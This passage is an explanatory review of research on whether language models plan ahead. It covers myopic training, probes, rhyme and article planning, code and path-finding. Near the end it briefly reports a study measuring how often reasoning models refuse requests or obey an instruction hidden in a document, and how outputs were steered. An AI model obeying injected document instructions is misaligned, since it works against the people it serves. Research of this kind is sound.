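The average could also hide a few tokens for which preparation matters a great deal. If the two models did equally well on 49 of every 50 tokens, the whole gap would come from the remaining token, and the myopic model would give that token a probability about 400 times lower. An average gap of 0.12 would then be important if these tokens decided whether a long answer succeeds. Passages of 64 tokens are also too short to show preparation over several paragraphs.

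To study the effect of size, Wu and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models trained on similar data. They took eight of these models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and continued training them with either ordinary or myopic training. The training data was 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. The gap between the two kinds of training grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. They judged that pre-caching was no longer negligible in the largest model.

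This is evidence against the idea that better prediction makes preparation unnecessary, since the larger models predicted better and also relied more on pre-caching. But the Pythia results are harder to interpret than the GPT-2 results. The Pythia runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, because there was too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. Myopic training therefore had to replace solutions that may have depended on pre-caching. Part of the growing gap could come from what the larger models still had to relearn when training stopped.

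### Predicting a response from its prompt

The GPT-2 results suggest that most of the useful information in hidden states is there because it helps predict the next token. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drew a much stronger conclusion from probes, arguing that a model plans parts of its whole response as soon as it has read the prompt.

They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a basic version and a version trained to follow instructions. From the hidden states of the prompt, their probes predicted six properties of the coming response:

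- its length in tokens
- the number of reasoning steps in a maths solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether it would agree with true statements and disagree with false ones

The probes beat random guessing on all six. They also worked, though less accurately, on a different dataset for the same task, so they hadn't just learned the quirks of one set of prompts. Within each model family, the probes did better on larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. The models were poor at estimating how long their own answers would be, even though a probe could predict the length well.

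Beating random guessing is weak evidence of planning, though, because the prompt contains many clues about the response. A teacher who reads an exam question can often predict how long the answer will be and whether a weak student will get it right, without knowing the student's plans. A probe can do the same if the hidden states describe the question. A useful control would be to train a second probe to predict the same responses from another model's hidden states for the same prompts. If it did equally well, the information would come from the prompts and not from the first model's preparation.

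Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at different points during the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They suggested that a model begins with an overall plan, then concentrates on individual tokens, and finally returns to the plan. But they had trained the probes on hidden states from the prompt, and the network may represent the same information differently in the middle of a sentence, where those probes would miss it.

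Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a probe's ability to predict a later token doesn't show that the model planned it. For example, if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its later tokens, but the model needs no plan to write them.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment to see whether the information the probe detected affected the story. The prompt gave the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, the probe worked about as well as before. Hanna and Ameisen then paired prompts that had led to different animals. At the last token of one prompt, they replaced the hidden states in every layer with those from the other prompt. If the probed information decided the animal, the story should have switched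 to the other prompt's animal.

That happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the animal didn't change. Llama-3-8B responded more than the others. The models may still have chosen the animal early but stored the choice at several positions, since the rest of the original prompt was still available. Even so, the experiment shows that the place where the probe succeeded had little effect on the outcome.

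The models had little need to choose words early in these stories. In one, "a small, curious fox" enters a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious, so the model could have left the choice until it reached the noun. Dong and colleagues had left open whether the information they found influences the response. *Where's the Plan?* reports a similar mismatch across three model families. A strong probe result at some position didn't guarantee that changing the hidden state there would change the output.

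### What a model knows before it has finished reasoning

Written reasoning is a harder test because the answer may depend on many steps the model hasn't written yet. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a probing method called Tele-Lens on 12 tasks, from general knowledge questions to mathematics and logic puzzles. At each token of the reasoning, they tried to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

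Xu and colleagues studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model's reasoning was more direct and regular, and typically at most a tenth as long, so they treated that model as an upper bound on how much a model might plan.

One of the tasks was parity, which asks whether a certain digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a list. Every occurrence flips the answer, so a partial count doesn't help predict the result. The models solved it by counting through the list in writing, but without written reasoning their answers were about as accurate as guesses.

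After the trained model processed the next-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 51%, no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability was 97%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 51% and 94%. Although the whole list was in the prompt from the beginning, the model evidently didn't work out the answer ahead of its written count. The results were similar on a task that asks whether two points lie on the same loop of a graph, where the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

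Xu and colleagues conclude that the models plan only a short way ahead. There is strong evidence that the models don't work out the final answer far in advance. But they could still have a plan, just as someone starting a long division knows the procedure before knowing the result. The models may have represented "count every digit, then report the parity" from the start, and a probe for the final answer can't detect that.

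On questions that mostly require knowledge, the probe detected a rough signal within the first few tokens of reasoning. This was clearest on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Dong and colleagues had also used CommonsenseQA when they predicted a model's choice from its prompt. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from differences in the tasks.

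The early signal was less accurate than the model's own answer when it had to respond immediately, and much less accurate than its answer after reasoning. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal reflects a general impression of the question, not a solution worked out in advance. (A probe can also miss information, so its accuracy is only a lower limit on what the network has computed.)

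The probe's signal was still good enough to use. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was very confident after five tokens, which happened on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and none of the parity problems. Average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

The other two probes also showed little long-range preparation. For the trained model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, but accuracy then declined on most tasks. Accuracy stayed high for longer on parity and the graph task, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. Qwen3-32B's later tokens were much harder to predict, especially on those two tasks, because its writing was less regular.

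A probe can predict how long a model's reasoning will be even if the model hasn't planned the steps. The trained model's early hidden states predicted the length well on parity, where a longer list takes longer to count and the model can see how long the list is. The predictions were unreliable on the graph task, where the length depends on the path between the two points, which the model has to find first. A similar cue in the input could explain some of Dong and colleagues' success in predicting response length and reasoning steps.

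### Looking ahead by a paragraph

Preparing ahead might help models more in essays and reports, since a paragraph has to fit the rest of the text. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for such preparation in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. They tried to reconstruct each paragraph from the model's hidden states at the blank line before it, using two methods. First, they copied the hidden states into a run with an empty context and let the model continue. Second, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which a separate program converted into text.

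They scored each reconstruction by its similarity to the original paragraph. The copied states scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. For comparison, the model scored 0.20 when given no information, 0.50 when given the paragraph's first five tokens, and 0.82 when it generated the paragraph again from the full context. So the blank line carried about as much information as the first five tokens.

Most of that information was about the topic. An AI judge found that 76% of the linear map's reconstructions were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared moderately specific details with the original. For the copied states, the figures were 43% and 15%. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to extract an outline of the whole response just after the prompt. The general subject often matched, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal details with the real one.

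Another experiment used Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of unrelated topics, with one paragraph per topic. The reconstructions had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 shortly before the break between paragraphs, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model forms its plan for a paragraph mostly when it reaches the break.

That conclusion may be too strong. A hidden state from the middle of a sentence will naturally make the copy continue that sentence, so the model could have stored the next topic there without the copy reaching it. The researchers also did not establish how much the information they extracted affects what the model writes.

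### How far ahead, by type of task

These experiments don't support a single number for how far ahead language models compute. The distance in tokens seems to matter less than the number of dependent steps needed to compute the later word. "York" takes few steps because it follows from a fact the model has already retrieved. The answer to a parity problem may be only a few tokens away, but the model can't compute it until it has finished counting.

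The evidence suggests that when language models write ordinary prose, they prepare for the next few tokens and represent the general topic of the coming paragraph. There is little evidence that they plan whole responses in detail. Regular text, such as counting upward, can be predictable much further ahead, but mostly because each step follows a known pattern. On knowledge questions, a model often has a rough answer before it starts to reason, and it can sometimes skip the reasoning without losing accuracy.

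Preparing for later tokens clearly improves performance on arithmetic. Networks learned through ordinary training to calculate and store partial results that only later tokens would use, and models without this ability did much worse. But when a problem needs more sequential steps than the network's layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

The tests that could best distinguish preparation from coincidence used small models. Wu and colleagues tested models only up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the myopia gap was still growing at that size. Much larger models may therefore prepare more than these results suggest.

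## Whether a planned word shapes the words before it, and how this changes with scale

A model that writes "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" may select "accountant" before it writes "an", or it may have learned that "an" is common after such openings. Researchers can't tell which from probes, so they have started to change the hidden states that represent a later word and check whether the words before it change.

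Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that fit that word. After "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation could stop it from writing "Austin" after "is". That would be forward planning only, since the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. In the accountant sentence, the article depends on the noun, so a representation of "accountant" that caused "an" would meet both conditions.

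A model could meet both conditions without comparing "accountant" with any other noun, so they require less than planning in the strict sense does. But the later word must still affect an earlier one, and most of the probing experiments couldn't establish that.

Researchers first have to find the representation of a single word among the thousands of numbers in a hidden state before they can run such a test. Several groups train an extra network that converts part of the model's computation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each nonzero number, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or the end of a line of verse. Researchers can then trace which features activate which others (a circuit), and check the circuit by setting a feature to zero or increasing it while the model writes.

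### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence comes from the carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using an extra network of 30 million features. The model normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line, and the features for "rabbit" and its alternative, "habit", were active at the line break.

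To find where the choice took effect, the researchers suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. The choice also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. So this couplet meets both conditions.

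Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, it normally wrote about a "peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", a line that leads up to its last word. Another successful case, about a bot named Claude, ended in "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words don't lead up to "green". The 70% therefore measures forward planning, and the rate of backward planning must be lower.

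The method also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems that Lindsey and colleagues examined. In the rest, either the extra network had no feature for the planned word or the model hadn't planned one. They estimate that their circuits gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples to show that a mechanism exists, not to measure how common it is.

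*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn the description back into a hidden state. The description of the hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then pushed the model's hidden state in the corresponding direction. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house".

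This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the hidden state outright instead of pushing it, Opus 4.6 kept the same rhyme, whereas Haiku consistently changed it. They suggest that the plan in Opus may be in a different layer or spread over several tokens, or that their method reconstructs it imperfectly. Opus, the newer model, may also have learned the line from its training text, because it completed the couplet with the same line as Haiku, which Anthropic had published in March 2025.

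### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, because Claude's weights aren't public and a few couplets can't show how planning changes with size. They began with the accountant problem, using 458 descriptions of professions and objects.

The correct article was "a" for 77% of the descriptions, so a model could score 77% by always writing "a", as the two smallest models did. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got some of the "an" cases right, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them. An overall accuracy score would therefore greatly overstate how well the small models matched the article to the noun.

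The smaller models often represented the later word in advance. In a second task, they had to continue a text such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb depends on the number that comes after it. Some calculated the number correctly but didn't use it to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and fed into features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this link by setting the planned-word features to zero in cases where a model had correctly chosen "an", which lowered the probability of "an". They also increased those features to five times their normal level in cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a", and the probability of "an" rose a lot. Increasing randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change to the planned-word features had much effect when the correct article was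 "a", presumably because the model could get "a" right just by choosing the more common article.

The intervention also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they had part of the same mechanism. When they failed on "an", far fewer planned-word features were active than when they succeeded. The smallest models rarely had any active planned-word features.

Features for a planned word such as "accountant" influenced the choice of "an" mostly through other features, including those for the article. To check whether the effect came instead from a direct link between the two words, which often occur together, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, leaving only the direct influence. The effects became much weaker, and increasing the planned-word features now hurt as often as it helped. The model could also have treated "an accountant" as a single unit of several tokens,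 but that is less plausible for "there is 1 dog", where the larger models showed the same pattern.

The results didn't fully carry over to Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. The planned-word features there responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender, and the models did worse.

### Whether a line leads up to its rhyme

In the article task, the planned word is only one or two tokens away, but a couplet requires a model to look further ahead. To avoid famous poems that the models might have memorised, Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed the couplets with an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

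The model's circuits differed from the one in Claude. It wrote the first part of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active, and the model retrieved the sound of the first line's last word and used it to choose the rhyme.

To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and increased those from a different couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fairly strong effect given that it normally rhymes only 60% of the time. The smaller models switched less often.

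The words in the middle of the line also changed, but those changes might not have made the new rhyme any easier, so they don't prove backward planning. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, then had the steered model fill it in. If the changed words had made the new rhyme easier, the model should have produced it more often after the steered line. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both lines.

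In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method and many more models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged the hidden states at the end of first lines with each rhyme, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference at a single token steered the model from one rhyme to the other. For most models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the natural rhyme did without steering.

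Steering Gemma2 9B towards a different rhyme often changed the words before the rhyming word. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", the model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

The test for backward planning removed the first line and asked the model to complete the second, which was missing only its last word, for example "And stood for years, enduring every". All 23 models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates.

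A poem's topic could explain part of this result. A first line ending in "night" is likely to introduce darkness or stars, and a second line on that subject may naturally end in "light". Steering makes this explanation less likely because it changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same. However, the average of many lines ending in "-ight" may also carry some of their shared subject matter.

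The two tests can give different results for the same line. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it produced the last word, which pushed it strongly towards the new rhyme even when the line's earlier words didn't lead there. That could hide a small contribution from those words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so any help had to come from the second line. Their test can detect weaker preparation, but it doesn't show that the preparation makes much difference when the model has the whole poem.

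Both results fit a model that mainly prepares the last few words of a line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried most of the rhyme's influence. Across four examples, copying the output of these heads from a steered run reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually had a significant effect only towards the end of the second line.

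Hanna and Ameisen also saw signs of short-range preparation. In a small minority of the largest model's couplets, a feature for a rhyming word, such as "night", became active a few words before the word was written. When they added such features while the models continued children's stories, the models, especially the larger ones, sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". Few outputs contained the word, made sense and prepared for the word, and the results depended on how strongly they increased the feature.

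### Rhyme information at the line break

Claude's "rabbit" features were active at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui looked for a planned rhyme at the same position in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, about eight tokens earlier, and tested them on 200 more. The probes did well on the largest models. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

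Some of this information might accumulate at the line break just because the break comes right after the rhyming word. Ma and Rui therefore compared the line break with the first token of the second line. The line break gave better predictions, and its advantage was greatest in the largest model of each family.

They then tested whether the models used the information. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied hidden states from one prompt into the other. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's first line when they replaced the hidden states at one position in every layer.

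| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B clearly used the rhyme information at the line break. In this model, changing the last word had a strong effect in the early layers, but around layer 30 of 62 the effect moved to the line break. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. Each figure in the table comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 lines each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. However, the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large to be a sampling accident.

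Maar and colleagues found much the same with steering. All their models responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly to steering at the line break. Size can't be the only cause, because a 70-billion-parameter model from another family apparently didn't respond as strongly there as Gemma2 9B did.

A model that doesn't use the line break may still prepare for its rhyme. Because "fright" stays in the context, the model can attend to it from any later word without copying the rhyme elsewhere. Ma and Rui measured only how the second line ended, so their results don't show whether the rhyme affected the earlier words in that line. A strong effect at the last word doesn't prove planning either, because changing the hidden state at "fright" is much like changing the prompt, which would affect even a model that selected its rhyme only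 at the last word.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin injected a word at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme at the end of the line stayed the same. An intervention at the line break can therefore strongly affect the text without changing any plan.

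Jacopin also replaced Gemma's entire hidden state at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme, which avoided the need to find the right feature. The second poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two hidden states did differ, so the line break contained some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme. Jacopin concludes that the Claude result may not extend to models this small, and doesn't treat the failure as a refutation of that result.

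### Planning in code and the effect of instruction tuning

The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that improvised the carrot couplet does appear to plan some of its code. Nainani and colleagues looked for features that promoted a token the model would write later. They counted a case as planning if suppressing those features removed the later token from the program and changed both the next token and at least one token in between. They excluded cases where the output became nonsense or the later token already appeared in the prompt.

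In one task, the model had to write a Python program that sorted a list of pairs by their second element. After the name of the list, it wrote a comma, which left room for an instruction to sort by element 1 (Python counts from 0). Features for "1" were already active before the comma. When researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

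The researchers applied their method to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model (the version trained to follow requests) had solved. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and couldn't classify the other 36. The model sometimes switched between planning and improvising within a single program. Since the same small model improvised the couplet, planning seems to depend on the task as well as on the model's size.

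The base version, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. This might mean that tuning improves planning, but the planning tasks may also have been harder, and the tuned model's perfect score reflects how the researchers chose the tasks.

The base model failed a task that required a formula for tetrahedral numbers. It had features for "2", which belonged to the correct formula, and for a minus sign, which belonged to a wrong one. It wrote the wrong formula, but when the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the right one. In this case the base model had already prepared the right token but lacked a way to favour it over the wrong one. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. Maar and colleagues also found that planning scores tended to be higher for instruction-tuned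 models than for base models.

### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues say implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen found that only their 14-billion-parameter model reliably matched "an" to its noun. The results differ partly because the two studies gave the models different tasks.

Maar and colleagues also tested articles, using questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". When they steered a model from one noun to the other at the question mark, the balance between "a" and "an" shifted in the right direction in all 23 models. This shows that steering towards a noun can affect the article, but not that the noun has a strong enough effect without steering to produce the right one. Hanna and Ameisen found that their mid-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, often got "an" wrong by themselves but improved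 when the researchers strengthened the features for the noun.

Steering may also change more than the plan. The average hidden state for questions about eyes may already contain a tendency to write "an", in which case adding it would change the article even if the planned noun had no effect. Hanna and Ameisen ruled out a similar explanation by freezing the other features, but Maar and colleagues had no equivalent check in their article experiment.

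Failed interventions are hard to interpret too. A model may be planning with features the researchers didn't find, or they may have found the right features but changed them too little. In one of Jacopin's tests on Qwen3 0.6B, replacing a single injected feature with another raised the target word's probability from 3.5 times its normal level to 33,860 times. That probability was still below 1%, so the apparent size of an effect also depends on how it is measured. Jacopin notes that the steering directions used by Maar and colleagues vary in size between models, from about 4 in a small Llama model to 116 in a small Gemma model. Multiplying each by 1.5 therefore doesn't steer every model equally strongly.

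Other disagreements probably reflect real differences between models. Ma and Rui used the same prompts and method for every family but found the line break important in only one model. They don't know which aspect of that model's design or training causes this.

The rest depends on how strictly planning is defined. Nearly all of these models plan if planning only requires that changing an early hidden state alters a later word. A stricter definition also requires the model to choose the words in between to lead up to the later word. The evidence for this is good for articles and verbs, fairly good for the last few words of a rhyming line, and weak for whole lines in open models. Claude's couplets are still the clearest case of a plan that shapes most of a line.

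### How scale affects hidden lookahead

In experiments that compare models of different sizes, larger models usually look ahead more. In Qwen3, both forward and backward planning improved with size, and forward planning improved sooner. The planning scores that Maar and colleagues measured also rose with size, as did the myopia gap that Wu and colleagues measured with a different method.

The trend has exceptions. Llama 3 70B made no detectable use of the line break, and in Jacopin's tests Qwen3 0.6B responded more strongly to steering than Qwen3 1.7B. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from tasks in which one later word clearly constrains an earlier one. The results for Opus 4.6 involve a single couplet.

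Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A network has to represent the later word and also learn how to prepare for it, which differs for articles, verbs and rhymes. It may learn this only after it has exhausted simpler ways of improving its predictions, such as always writing "a", which works for most nouns. Teacher forcing may delay planning further, since training supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a".

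If that is right, models will acquire lookahead piece by piece, starting with common, easy cases, rather than suddenly gaining a general ability to plan. Studies of the models' circuits support this. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that mattered for rhymes contributed little to answering questions, and Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets.

These findings suggest that scale doesn't make lookahead unnecessary. Removing the features for "accountant" lowered the probability of "an" in models that reliably write it, so their better predictions depended at least partly on working out the noun first. The removal made little difference to "a", which word frequencies were usually enough to predict. In these studies, larger models tended to do more lookahead inside the network, which a reader can't see in the finished sentence.

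## How models represent and use alternatives

Evidence that a model prepares for a later word doesn't show that it represents alternatives to that word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its carrot couplet, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the second line began, but another model could select "rabbit" immediately and prepare for that word alone.

A model may represent several continuations in its hidden states or name several options in its written reasoning, and a program outside the model may collect several complete answers. Each can occur without the others. For example, a program can collect a hundred answers from a model that represents only one answer in each run.

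### What token probabilities leave out

Next-token probabilities are weak evidence for all three because they don't show how much the choice of token affects what follows. A model might be equally likely to begin its answer with "Okay" or "Alright", and usually the choice makes no difference. But Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, found a prompt where it did. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model complied with the request 70% of the time after beginning "Okay, so I need to", but 40% of the time after beginning "Alright, so I need to".

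They can't show whether different samples contain different ideas, either. A model that writes small variations of one program can have the same entropy (a standard measure of spread) as one that writes entirely different programs, as Wang, Cassano and colleagues point out in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (2025). A model can also be uncertain about every word and still discuss only one option in its reasoning.

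Sampling whole continuations gives a better picture of what a model leaves open. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) applied this method to temporarily ambiguous sentences. In "While the man hunted the deer", for instance, the deer may be the man's prey or the subject of the next clause. The share of completions that fit each reading shows how much probability the model gives it. The paper concludes that models can track several readings in parallel. But each completion follows only one reading, which the model might not adopt until the next word is sampled.

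### Information about a route not taken

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternatives in the hidden states of small Transformers they had trained to find paths through graphs. Each graph had up to 28 nodes, including side branches added as clutter. Two routes sharing only their endpoints led from the start to the goal, and either was a correct answer. Decoy routes of the same length left the start but ended elsewhere. If a model had found only the route it wrote, its hidden states should contain no more information about the other correct route than about a decoy.

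The hidden states for one prompt contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, so the researchers trained a separate network to compress them into one of 256 codes. They then counted how often each code occurred together with each route. From these counts they calculated the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

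It is zero when $A$ and $B$ are independent. An advantage over probes is that the compressing network never trains on the routes, so it can't learn to solve the puzzle itself.

The table covers models trained to predict one token at a time and models trained to predict two. The third column shows the ratio of information about the unused correct route to information about a decoy, using only problems the model solved.

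| Route length, with both ends | Training | Unused route relative to decoy | Routes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes | Two tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Two tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

On short problems, the hidden states clearly contained information about a correct route that the model didn't write, but the evidence is weaker on long problems. In the long problems, two of the three main routes from the start reached the goal, so a model that picked one at random and followed it perfectly could succeed up to two-thirds of the time. The next-token model's 60% accuracy therefore doesn't show that it had learned to choose a route. If it hadn't, that might explain why it had so little extra information about the other correct route.

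The drop from 7.60 to 1.45 doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because the short problems had two decoys and the long ones had one. The researchers also assigned a single code to each whole route in the short problems, but averaged the information about individual nodes in the long ones.

At each length, the more accurate model had the higher ratio. Two models per length are too few to establish a trend, but the results provide no evidence that better predictors stop representing alternatives.

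These ratios don't show that the models compared the two routes. Either answer was correct, so the task didn't favor one, and a network that works backwards from the goal would find both as a by-product. The researchers also didn't change the hidden states to see whether the information affected the answer. The codes are also very coarse, with a reconstruction error on the short problems of about 75% of the size of the original hidden states. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore use the measure only for comparisons within one experiment. It describes averages over many problems, not individual ones.

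They used the same method to study how far ahead the models prepared. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's hidden states contained the most information about the next token's computation, and only about a fifth as much about the computation ten tokens later. In path-finding, the information didn't decrease steadily with distance. On short problems, the hidden states contained more information about the second node after the start than about the first, as they would if the model worked back from the goal. Training on two tokens at a time made no consistent difference.

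### Where an answer forks

In longer answers, a single token can decide which conclusion a model reaches. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such tokens in answers from GPT-3.5. They took one answer to each question and went through it token by token. Wherever another token had a probability of at least 5%, they substituted it and had the model finish the answer 30 times. They then used a statistical test to look for places where the mix of final answers changed abruptly.

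One question depended on identifying an American actress born on a particular date. For the first 33 tokens, the model's most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia", after which it almost always answered Mia Sara. Other forks occurred at tokens that seem harmless, such as an opening bracket in a maths solution.

The share of answers with a fork varied by task. The test found no forks in answers to simple coin-flip puzzles, but at least one in 27% of answers to grade-school maths problems, 43% on a broad academic knowledge benchmark, and 63% on a task that required joining the last letters of four names. Each percentage comes from about 30 questions, because analysing a single answer took roughly a million tokens.

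Bigelow and colleagues suggest that language models may choose their output as they generate it. A person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" by accident would probably correct it, whereas a model might continue with a story about a hole. But the model could produce the same output if it had prepared both continuations and random sampling selected one.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, therefore examined the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B. They trained a probe on these states to predict, for each token, the mix of final answers the model would reach if it continued from there. As a control, which Dong and colleagues' experiment lacked, they trained a second probe on the hidden states of a different model, Gemma-2-2B, as it read the same text.

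The probe on Llama's own hidden states had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for the probe on Gemma's. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. Most of the useful information was therefore available from the text itself, but Llama's hidden states seem to have contained some more about where its answer might go. The experiment used only ten questions, and the probes were trained and tested on different tokens from the same answers, which probably made the task easier for both. Gemma is also smaller, so its hidden states may be less informative about any text.

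Zur and colleagues also tried to steer Llama towards particular answers. In a question about whether a bookseller made a profit or a loss, steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", then almost stopped working. Across four examples, steering tended to work better at points where the model still had a reasonable chance of reaching that answer without steering. This fits the idea that alternatives are available for a while and then stop being available, though four examples are too few to show how common the pattern is.

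Kortukov and colleagues applied similar methods to models that reason before answering. They studied choices such as whether to refuse a request and whether to obey an instruction hidden in a document. Between 23% and 88% of prompts led to both outcomes within ten runs, depending on the model and the type of choice. Probes on the hidden states at the end of each sentence identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on finished answers did much worse, so the models seem to represent likely choices differently from choices they have already made. The study had no second model for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the probes learned from the text alone.

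The researchers then used these forecasts to control the models. At each step, the model generated several candidate sentences, and a separate program compared them and kept the one whose hidden state most strongly predicted the desired behaviour. This changed the models' behaviour with almost no loss of quality.

### Choosing among complete answers

A program can also wait until several answers are complete before it chooses one, which is a crude form of lookahead. In majority voting, it picks the most common final answer. In best-of-$n$ sampling, it collects $n$ answers and keeps the one that a checker scores highest. The checker might be a set of software tests, a program that verifies proofs or another language model.

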